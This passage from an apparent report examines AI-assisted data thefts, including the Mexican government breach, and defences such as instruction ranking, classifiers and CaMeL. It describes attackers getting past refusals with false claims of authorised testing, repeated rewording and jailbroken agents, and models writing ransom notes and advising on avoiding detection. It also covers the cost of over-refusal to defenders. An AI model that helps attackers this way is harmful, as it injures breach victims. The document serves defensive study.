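The false claim was hard to detect because organisations hire people to attack their systems, and those people ask a code generator for the same things as a thief. Their work is legal because of a contract, which the model has no access to. Claude could ask for proof of authorisation but could not check the answer with the tax authority. It identified the one request that an honest tester would have had little reason to make and interpreted it correctly, but then helped the same user anyway.

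The Nx attackers had made a similar claim, and Wiz found that it made assistants refuse more often. But the Nx script ran by itself on each victim's computer, so nobody could try again after a refusal. In the Mexican case, the attacker could read each refusal and change the next prompt. The length of the job probably helped too, since in Kumar and Maple's tests of Copilot, refusals that held in chat failed in long coding tasks.

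### Denials and corroboration

None of the agencies confirmed a breach to Bloomberg, and four of the eight it named denied one or said they had found none. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) analyses files from a server the attacker had used, so part of Gambit's account can be checked against it.

| Organisation | Response reported by Bloomberg | What Oasis Security found |
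|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | No evidence of a breach in its access logs | Files possibly from a tax system |
| National electoral institute | No breach identified in recent months | Not named |
| State of Jalisco | Denied a breach, said only federal networks were affected | Not named |
| Monterrey water utility | No intrusion detected in the second half of 2025 | Login details for a regional water system |
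| Mexico City civil registry | No answer | Birth, marriage and death records |
| State of Michoacán | No answer | Named as a target |
| State of Tamaulipas | No answer | Named as a target |
| State of Mexico | No answer | Not named |

SOCRadar also names Mexico City's health department, which would bring the total to nine.

Some of the denials are stronger than others. Monterrey's statement covers only the period up to 31 December, four days after the first activity in the recovered logs. The tax authority relied on its own access logs, and the attacker had asked Claude about deleting logs, although there is no proof that they deleted any there. Jalisco's claim that only federal networks were affected is hard to reconcile with the tax authority's denial. The evidence that Jalisco and the electoral institute were breached is the weakest, since it comes only from Gambit.

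Oasis found internal login details and extracted personal records on the server, so the attacker very likely broke into some Mexican government systems. But Oasis did not independently count 195 million taxpayers, and it describes the tax files only as potentially related to a tax administration. The files also would not prove when the data left the tax authority, because criminals often combine their own thefts with data from older leaks. Some of the evidence comes from reports that language models wrote for the attacker, and such reports can contain exaggerated claims of success.

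Gambit had a commercial interest in a dramatic story. On the day Bloomberg published, the company came out of secrecy and announced $61 million in funding. In its blog post, Gambit used the theft to argue that organisations should put recovery ahead of prevention. This does not make its findings false. The case is better documented than the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, because investigators outside Anthropic had the attacker's own files. In the espionage campaign, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. Check Point Research (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed that account because Anthropic published no technical evidence that others could check.

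### What the attacker could have done without AI

A skilled person could have carried out each part of the break-in by hand. Gambit found that the attacker exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Oasis describes outdated software and websites with weak login protection, problems that human attackers have exploited for decades. CovertSwarm, a company that tests clients' security, believes that the attacker had access to a government network before using AI to run the operation. If so, Claude mainly helped extend a break-in that had already begun.

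Gambit argues that "no amount of prevention investment would have made this attack impossible". That may be true, but updated software and better login protection would probably have made the attack much harder.

Claude's 75% share of the remote activity does not mean that it caused 75% of the harm, because one command can copy a whole database while hundreds of others may achieve nothing. The attacker chose to target the Mexican government, but Claude influenced some later choices, since the attacker asked it which other systems might hold identity records.

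The biggest difference was probably the volume of work. The attacker used more than 400 custom scripts and had a model read material from 305 servers. One person could not have read all of that in seven weeks, and a team would have cost money and added people who could reveal the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, similarly concludes that other attacks used familiar techniques, but that AI did the work that had previously required a well-funded group.

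How much AI helps an attacker also depends on the attacker's skill. Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied logs that attackers had left behind and found that beginners could build working malicious programs but had trouble improving them, while experts achieved far more. Nobody has identified the attacker in Mexico, so it is impossible to say whether Claude supplied skills they lacked or just saved them time.

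### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic told Bloomberg it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It said it uses examples of misuse to improve Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6 includes probes that can interrupt it. The bans could not recover data the attacker had already copied. Anthropic's statement suggests that it acted on information from Gambit, although every prompt had passed through its own servers.

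OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but said its tools had refused the attempts to break its rules. This conflicts with Gambit's findings. GPT-4.1 may have treated requests to summarise documents as ordinary office work, which would explain the 2,597 reports. But Gambit also found that ChatGPT advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the risk of detection, which OpenAI's statement does not explain.

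In September 2026, Anthropic reported that all the malicious cyber activity it had found since December involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It had found none involving Fable or Mythos, its more capable models, which have additional safeguards. The finding is encouraging, but it covers only activity that Anthropic detected.

### Other thefts with coding agents

Criminals had used Claude Code in much the same way before the Mexican case. Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes an attacker who stole data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. In standing instructions to Claude Code, the attacker falsely claimed to be an authorised security tester.

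The attacker threatened to publish the victims' files rather than lock them. The stolen data included social security numbers, bank details and patient information. Claude Code sorted it, examined victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical information with partners and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. Anthropic did not report whether any victim paid.

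The false claim of authorisation worked again in Mexico, about four months after Anthropic described it publicly, and it kept working in later cases.

| Made public | AI tools | Reported victims | Data | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Code | At least 17 organisations | Medical, financial and identity records | Anthropic's investigation |
| February 2026 | Claude Code, GPT-4.1 | Nine Mexican government bodies | About 150 GB, including tax records | Attacker's files found online |
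| June 2026 | Claude Code, Codex | At least 14 companies | Company data and passwords | Owner of a hijacked server |
| September 2026 | Claude | At least 14 organisations, mostly linked to European politics | 12 to 26 GB, including political opinions | Anthropic's investigation |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek agent | A European telecom company | Access to millions of patient records | Agent's open working folder |
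| November 2026 | Hermes agent | Targets including an insurer and 13 town halls | About 10 GB, including customer records | Attacker's open server |

The June case shows most clearly how little an attacker may need to know. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is based on more than 1,000 sessions from a hijacked server. The attacker often typed only a vague request and left Claude to research the target, write the attack code and collect the data. They also carelessly asked Claude to edit a CV with their full name on it.

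There were nine policy blocks from Claude in these sessions and one from Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, most of the blocks came after the theft, when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The attacker then reworded the request and got suggestions. The logs do not show that the attacker made any money. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation old when OALABS published its findings.

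Anthropic's September report describes further thefts. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. The attacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, as well as student applications, some of them from minors. The attacker then combined the stolen data with older leaks to create a search service where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. In another case, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers.

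Both cases in November involved jailbroken agents that did not use Claude. The security company Malbear Labs found that an agent based on a DeepSeek model had spent two weeks attacking a European telecom company (Mascellino, 2026, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). *IA autônoma invadiu operadora de telecomunicações na Europa por 2 semanas* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026) adds that the campaign also affected 13 organisations hosted on the company's systems. A person chose the targets and checked on progress while the agent did the rest. *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent reached a database with millions of patient records. The number of patients whose data left the company may be much lower, since the agent could have reached records without copying them.

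The other attacker spoke French and had little technical skill. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026), this person could not find their own output files but still stole an insurer's customer database and files from 13 town halls. They used a version of the Hermes agent with its refusals removed against more than 50 targets in nine days, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker typed 1,801 orders in misspelled French and that the agent sent 5,779 requests to its model.

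Most of the evidence so far has come from companies that sell security or AI, but governments have begun to confirm such attacks too. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure.

### Bans, refusals and attackers who switch models

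A ban works best against someone who depends on one account. The attacker in Mexico was already using two companies' models. The attacker in the June case used a copy of a software developer's Claude installation, and the French-speaking activist ran an entire campaign on stolen access keys. Anthropic also found resellers that replace stolen keys as they stop working. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off its owner, and the attacker's activity can easily look like the owner's until someone investigates.

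Attackers can also change models. Cisco Talos observed one attacker switch to an uncensored model, which completed the task without refusing. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* describes a group called CyberCartel that combined models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. The group did not necessarily steal data from all of them, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* claims that it stole data from over 400 institutions.

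State-backed groups have also begun giving routine work to AI. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after doing so. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) describes one such campaign in October, which used DeepSeek-based agents against more than 200 organisations in eleven days. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine of them. Even with a low success rate, an attacker can do a lot of damage if each attempt costs almost nothing.

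This substitution makes refusals less useful, but they still have some value. Criminals still pay for stolen Claude access and take risks to get it, although free models with fewer restrictions are available. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Criminals probably would not go to this trouble if the alternatives were as good. Keeping attackers away from the best models can therefore limit what they achieve against well-defended targets, even if weaker models are good enough for badly maintained ones.

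Refusals also take up an attacker's time and may stop people who give up easily. The published cases cannot show how often this happens, because researchers learn about attacks from victims and from logs that careless attackers leave behind. Someone who gives up after three refusals has no victims, so nobody investigates. These cases therefore probably make guardrails look weaker than they are against the average would-be criminal. They do show that refusals offer little protection against someone willing to spend an hour rewording requests.

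Making models refuse more requests would also hinder legitimate security work. OALABS ran into several policy blocks while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the attacker's logs. Its researchers oppose broader refusals, arguing that they would mostly obstruct defenders, since attackers can switch to less restricted models. This is a strong argument against refusing every request that sounds like hacking, but a weaker one against refusing requests that a legitimate tester rarely needs to make, such as hiding evidence from the client or estimating what stolen records would sell for. A vendor could also check a customer's identity and contract before allowing such work, instead of relying on what the customer types.

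Even when a ban does not stop an attacker, a vendor that runs the model on its own servers can see what the attacker is doing, warn the victims and give evidence to the police. Anthropic contacted victims and authorities in the ShinyHunters cases. Nobody can do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. The attackers who broke into the telecom company and the insurer in November used known flaws that the software makers had already fixed, so installing those fixes was a more basic measure available to both companies.

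## Training models to resist and filtering what they read

The attacker in Mexico needed about 40 minutes to get past Claude's refusals, and Noma's researchers got past Copilot's with a small change in wording. Companies that build models try to make such failures rarer by training the model to give less weight to text from less trusted sources and by running separate programs that check the model's input and output.

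### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a training method called the instruction hierarchy, which is meant to make a model prioritize instructions by their source. Instructions from the company that set up the tool rank highest, followed by those from the user, then those in web pages, files and tool results.

Attaching a label to each source is easy, but the model has to learn what to do with the labels. The training works roughly like this:

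1. The developers take ordinary requests with several parts, such as a request for a short Python program with comments in Spanish. They put one part in the standing instructions and the other in the user's message, and train the model to satisfy both. Without this step, the model might learn to ignore everything below the top rank.
2. They add conflicts between the company and the user. If the standing instructions limit a tool to programming and the user asks for a cake recipe, the correct answer is a refusal.
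3. They plant instructions in web pages and tool results. The correct answer is the one the model would have given if the planted text had not been there. If a software manual asks for a joke about penguins, the model should give the installation steps and leave out the joke. Another language model can write many variations of such planted text.
4. They adjust the model so that the correct answers become more likely.

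SecAlign, a later method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta, trains a model on two answers for each planted instruction, one that obeys it and one that ignores it. The training makes the answer that ignores the instruction more likely and the one that obeys it less likely.

Training makes a model more likely to resist manipulated prompts but doesn't guarantee it, because the model still predicts tokens and can give too much weight to a sentence from a low-ranked source. Bug reports also remain difficult because a coding agent has to act on some of the requests in them and ignore others.

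Ranking also fails when the attacker holds a trusted position. The script in the Nx theft posed as the user, so it had the user's rank. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and only the vendor's rules outrank the request.

### Classifiers

A classifier scores text rather than answering it. Its developers train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless, then choose a threshold score above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless work.

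Vendors can use classifiers to detect misuse in the user's request and planted instructions in files and tool results. Classifiers can also check the model's answer or, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the command an agent is about to run.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the article *Behold Mythos!*, the model's classifiers flag prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. The system then either refuses the prompt or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and informs the user. Passing it on means that a user with a harmless question can still get an answer, while an attacker gets less help.

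With a classifier in place, an attacker has to write text that gets past it and still manipulates the model. Vendors can also update a classifier without retraining the main model. But a classifier that checks only one message at a time can miss harm spread over a long task, as in Kumar and Maple's tests of Copilot.

### Test results from 2026

AI companies publish the results of a new model's safety tests in a document called a system card. Resistance to prompt injection improved considerably during 2026, but the test results are hard to compare because they depend on how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from failed ones.

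The result closest to code generators comes from Fable 5's system card. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker, given 200 attempts at each coding scenario, had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the overall change more modestly, calling Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, "broadly comparable" to two earlier models in resisting attacks on agents. Mythos 5 did, however, have the best result so far on an outside prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan.

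Claude Opus 5 followed in July. In a general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model controlled a web browser, but that is too few scenarios to rule out a small failure rate. If the true rate were 2.3% per scenario, a test of this size would still find no failures about 1 time in 20. OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

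*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports October results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its ranking of instructions and 97.13% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in outside content. The indirect injections therefore succeeded about 287 times as often (2.87% versus 0.01%). This matters for coding agents because they read so much material that the user did not write.

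Independent tests of the newest models mostly cover misuse other than malicious coding. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra helped in 1.4% of chemical attempts and 2.9% of biological attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon helped in 5.7% and 6.2%. Models could resist malicious coding requests better or worse than this, because coding requests have innocent uses much more often than weapons questions do.

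PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark plants instructions in long office tasks, with goals such as stealing data or installing ransomware. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, a perfect score on the other benchmarks showed only that their attacks were too weak.

Progress in refusing malicious coding requests seems to have levelled off. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused them about as often as other recent Claude models. In ordinary conversation, the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than its predecessors, but standing instructions on Anthropic's website improved its answers. Companies that use the model through their own software therefore need to write such instructions themselves.

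It is risky to compare results from different system cards. SuperAlign quotes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which no injection succeeded in a restricted coding environment even after 200 attempts. The later Opus 4.8 had an injection success rate of 2.09% in the test for Fable 5's system card. Anthropic probably made the test harder, since the newer model is unlikely to be so much easier to manipulate.

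OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates static jailbreak tests from conversations over several turns. A static test uses a fixed list of prompts, so it can show whether a model handles known attacks but gives little evidence of how the model handles an attacker who keeps changing the prompt. In studies that let attackers adapt to a specific published defence, the attackers broke most of the defences tested, including some that had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

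### Why a low rate adds up

Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 provides realistic values for p. Participants tried to break AI models' safeguards, and each message counted as an attempt. The contest was not specific to coding. The success rate was 2.8% across all attempts, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

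| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 11.4% | 70% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An attacker would need about 231 attempts for an even chance of succeeding against the strongest of these models, and only six against the weakest. The difference matters if the vendor watches for repeated attempts, because six are much easier to miss than 231.

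The assumption of independence is often wrong. If a model always fails in one scenario out of five and never in the other four, the attack success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after a thousand. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show a milder version of this. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. The formula predicts nearly 100% after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

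The contest results support this. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, although they sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. A few people probably sent a large share of the messages, and some were better at breaking models. The formula can also underestimate the risk to the defender, because an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt.

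The risk implied by a published percentage also depends on what it counts. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the formula gives an attacker with 200 attempts a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, only about one in 49,000 individual attempts succeeded. Digital Applied's account does not make clear which is meant.

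Independence does not matter for an attacker who wants many victims and does not care which ones. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and each has a 0.41% chance of obeying it, 41 will obey on average. Text planted in popular software packages or public documentation can reach that many agents.

### A detector with few false alarms and many wrong alarms

Planted text can also make a code generator write insecure code, which someone may later exploit to steal data. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026), Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan ran 2,800 trials on four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They manipulated comments, documentation and example code, and checked the generated code for five kinds of flaw, such as passwords written directly into a program.

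The average rate of insecure code rose from 3.5% with neutral text to 37.4% with manipulated text. The paper's breakdown by type of flaw gives a lower average for manipulated text, about 25%. The two averages should match, because the researchers ran equal numbers of trials for each type, but the increase is large either way. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

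The researchers then built a two-stage detector. Before the model writes anything, the detector looks for suspicious phrases, advice that contradicts security requirements, unusual wording and clusters of these cues just before the code. Afterwards, it scans the code for known flaws, traces untrusted input through the program and compares it with code written from a clean context. The check takes about half a second.

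On 560 cases set aside for testing, the detector caught 89.1% of the manipulated contexts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. The first stage alone caught 73.3% and the second alone caught 67.8%, so they complement each other. The effect of a 0.3% false alarm rate depends on how rare attacks are.

Take one million contexts, of which one in 10,000 is manipulated:

- There are 100 manipulated contexts. The detector catches 89 and misses 11.
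- There are 999,900 harmless contexts. The detector wrongly flags 0.3% of them, or about 3,000.
- The total is about 3,089 alarms, and 89 ÷ 3,089 is 2.9%.

Only about one in 35 alarms is real. The next table varies the frequency of attacks while keeping the detector's accuracy the same.

| Manipulated contexts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
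| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |

A team whose agents read 10,000 contexts a day would get about 30 false alarms a day and slightly less than one real one. Developers who have to investigate every alarm will soon start dismissing them, much as Claude Code's users approved nearly all permission prompts. For half the alarms to be real at this attack rate, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

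The team can get more out of the same detector by using it where attacks are more common. A bug report from a stranger is more likely to contain planted instructions than a file written by a colleague, so a check limited to outside text starts higher up in the table, where a larger share of alarms are real. The team can also limit how much each alarm interrupts work. The agent could leave out the flagged passage, or ask for confirmation only if the next step would send data somewhere. A detector whose alarms are wrong 34 times out of 35 can still be worth using if each alarm takes a few seconds to handle, but not if each one stops a day's work.

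Longer jobs produce more false alarms. The tested prompts had at most 512 tokens, while a coding agent may read hundreds of separate texts. If the detector has a 0.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless text, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless texts is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%.

The 0.3% false-alarm rate is uncertain. Even if all 560 test cases had been harmless, it would amount to fewer than two false alarms, so one more or one fewer would change it a lot. The comparison with a clean context also requires the text as it was before manipulation, which researchers have in an experiment but developers usually do not. Del Orbe and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to avoid the detector. Many of its first-stage checks depend on wording, which attackers can change.

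### Training models to write secure code

Some researchers have used training to make generated code more secure. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) audits three such methods. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, a set of numbers placed before the prompt. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on examples of secure code. PromSec scans a finished program for flaws, repairs it and rewrites the prompt until the scan finds no flaws.

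The researchers first measured security with each method's own metric. One manipulation reversed the security advice in the comments, and another rewrote the comments as a beginner's informal questions. When the advice was reversed, SVEN's rate of secure code fell 13 percentage points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. PromSec appeared to become more secure under every manipulation, reaching 98% in one test.

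That odd result led the researchers to check whether the programs worked. They ran all three methods on the same Python tasks and tested the programs for both function and security. The table compares the results of those tests with those from CodeQL, a widely used scanner that examines code without running it.

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL, no attack | Secure and working, no attack | Secure and working, reversed advice | Secure and working, beginner's questions |
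|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Most of the apparent security had little to do with attacks, because 60% of PromSec's programs did not work even without any manipulation. A program that does nothing useful can easily pass a scan for known flaws. In one example, the repaired program passed CodeQL and two other security checks but crashed as soon as it ran, because it treated an object as the wrong type of data.

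Tessa and colleagues summarise the results differently, writing that the share of secure and working code "collapses" under attack to between 3.4% and 17.6%. But this share was only 7.0% to 15.5% without an attack, and in some cases it rose slightly under attack. The measure is supposed to count only programs that pass every scanner and every test, so it cannot be higher than the share that pass the tests alone, yet the reported figures are. The test results in the table are therefore more reliable. They show a clear drop for PromSec and SVEN, while SafeCoder's results were already low without an attack.

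The audit used small or old models, such as CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and current models would probably write far more working code. Its point about measurement still applies, because a model trained to satisfy a scanner may write code that passes the scan but doesn't work. A company that trains a model this way also has to run the code and repeat the tests with misleading comments.

### The cost to legitimate security work

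Strict classifiers also block some legitimate security work, as OALABS found with Claude. Defenders may need to write code that exploits a flaw to prove the flaw exists, or take a malicious program apart to see how it works.

Anthropic said when it released Fable 5 that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively. They sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate could still be much higher among security workers. If these workers accounted for one session in 50 and the safeguards triggered in all of those sessions, that would add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

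The trained model seems to block less harmless work than the classifiers around it. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusals among its recent models, but the company's cybersecurity classifiers still blocked some harmless work with Mythos 5.1 in September. Good results on a general test of unnecessary refusals may therefore be much less relevant to someone who studies malicious software than to an office worker.

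Anthropic's main answer is to give different customers different safeguards. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that do legitimate security work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. The programme checks an organisation's purpose outside the conversation instead of relying on a claim typed into a prompt. This helps established companies most, because an independent researcher or a small charity may find it harder to prove what the work is for. Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones.

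## Limiting what a manipulated agent can reach

Refusal training and classifiers make successful attacks rarer but don't stop them all. Many security researchers therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and they try to limit the damage it can then do. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. Banks similarly train cashiers to spot fraud but also cap how much each cashier can pay out.

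Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a defence that works 99% of the time is a failure in application security. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) also recommends a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The researchers propose agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, and accept that such agents will be less useful. Deciding what to forbid is difficult because the limits must block attacks without stopping ordinary work.

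### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model without tools does that reading.

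This division still leaves a gap, which Willison explains with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the task correctly and has the quarantined model find the address. But an attacker who has planted text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

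CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the language Python. At this point no outside text has reached it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program step by step. If a step involves outside text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
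3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that looks at the labels and allows or denies the action.

A planted instruction can therefore change a value, but it cannot add a step to the program. The policies limit the harm from a changed value. For example, a policy can allow emails to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other. Neither protection depends on a model recognising the attack.

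### A private file and a public comment

Suppose a developer asks an agent to read the newest issue in a public repository, look up the answer in the company's private documentation and reply. Write R(v) for the set of people who may read a value v. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, give the usual rule for a value derived from two others, a and b:

R(v) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

Only people who may read both a and b may read the result. The agent may send v to a group G only if everyone in G belongs to R(v). In the example, the labels work out as follows:

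- Anyone may read the issue, so R(issue) is everyone.
- Only employees may read the documentation, so R(file) is the staff.
- The draft reply draws on both, so R(reply) is everyone ∩ staff, which is the staff.
- Everyone can read a comment on a public issue, and most of them are not staff, so the policy blocks the comment.

The agent could still read the file and post the same reply in a private repository. It could also post a public reply based on the issue alone. If the issue contained a hidden request for another private file, as in GitLost, the agent would not open that file, because the privileged model wrote the program before the issue was read.

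Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar case using FIDES, a related system. One model reads the stranger's issue directly, and an instruction in the issue may cause the model to open a file of passwords. FIDES allows this but then treats everything the agent has read as private, so it blocks the public comment. However, FIDES also blocks harmless public comments for the rest of the run unless a person approves them. CaMeL labels each value separately, so it can still allow those comments.

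These policies may not stop accidental leaks such as PixelLeak. Microsoft's policy for coding assistants blocks a public post only if the agent has read both private data and untrusted text. GitHub's labels mark the contents of private repositories as trusted, so an agent that had worked only on its employer's code could still publish screenshots of it. A stricter policy requiring approval to post any private data publicly could catch such uploads, but only if the software also labelled the screenshots as private.

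### What CaMeL does not protect

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. It therefore does nothing against jailbreaks, such as the one in Mexico, or against a script that poses as the user, as in the Nx theft.

It also does not check the agent's final response to the user. A summary of a malicious document may repeat a false instruction, which the user may then follow. A coding agent's answer could include insecure code that the developer later runs.

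An attacker can also influence which part of an approved plan the agent follows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and showed that a fake cookie notice could make an agent click a malicious advertisement. The plan allowed the agent to dismiss cookie notices, so the click did not violate the plan. A coding agent that plans to publish a program if its tests pass would be similarly vulnerable if an attacker could fake the test results.

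Information can also leak indirectly through the number of times a program repeats an action, its error messages and its running time, all of which can depend on a secret (Tallam and Miller). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies specific gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, if CaMeL blocks a program, it tries again with a new one, so an attacker could learn a little about a secret from each blocked attempt. Such an attack would take much more effort than the attacks on GitHub's agents, and it matters most for short secrets such as passwords.

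The biggest problem for code generators is that CaMeL plans its steps before it reads untrusted data. Foerster and colleagues write that designs of this type struggle when the untrusted data itself determines which steps are necessary. This happens a lot in programming, because an agent cannot plan a repair in detail before it has read the error message, and each test result may change what it should do next. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that CaMeL's evaluation covered web and email agents, not programming.

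### Benchmark results and lost tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks into which researchers plant attacks. Tallam and Miller cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of tasks. Other researchers' reruns have found lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half. Both papers present competing defences, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to its test setup, so CaMeL's own developers might have got better results.

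Garby and colleagues show how much of the loss comes from the policies by running CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. The separation of plan and data applied in both cases.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, checks off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2, checks on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (71%) |
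| MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

The separation stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. Switching on the checks stopped the rest, but CaMeL then completed only about half as many tasks. Some banking tasks require the agent to take payment details from a bill or a website, which a policy against untrusted data forbids. The completion rates are imprecise because they come from 16 tasks repeated three times. Leaving the checks off can still be unsafe. In the private documentation example, the plan itself included the file, so only the policy kept its contents out of the public comment.

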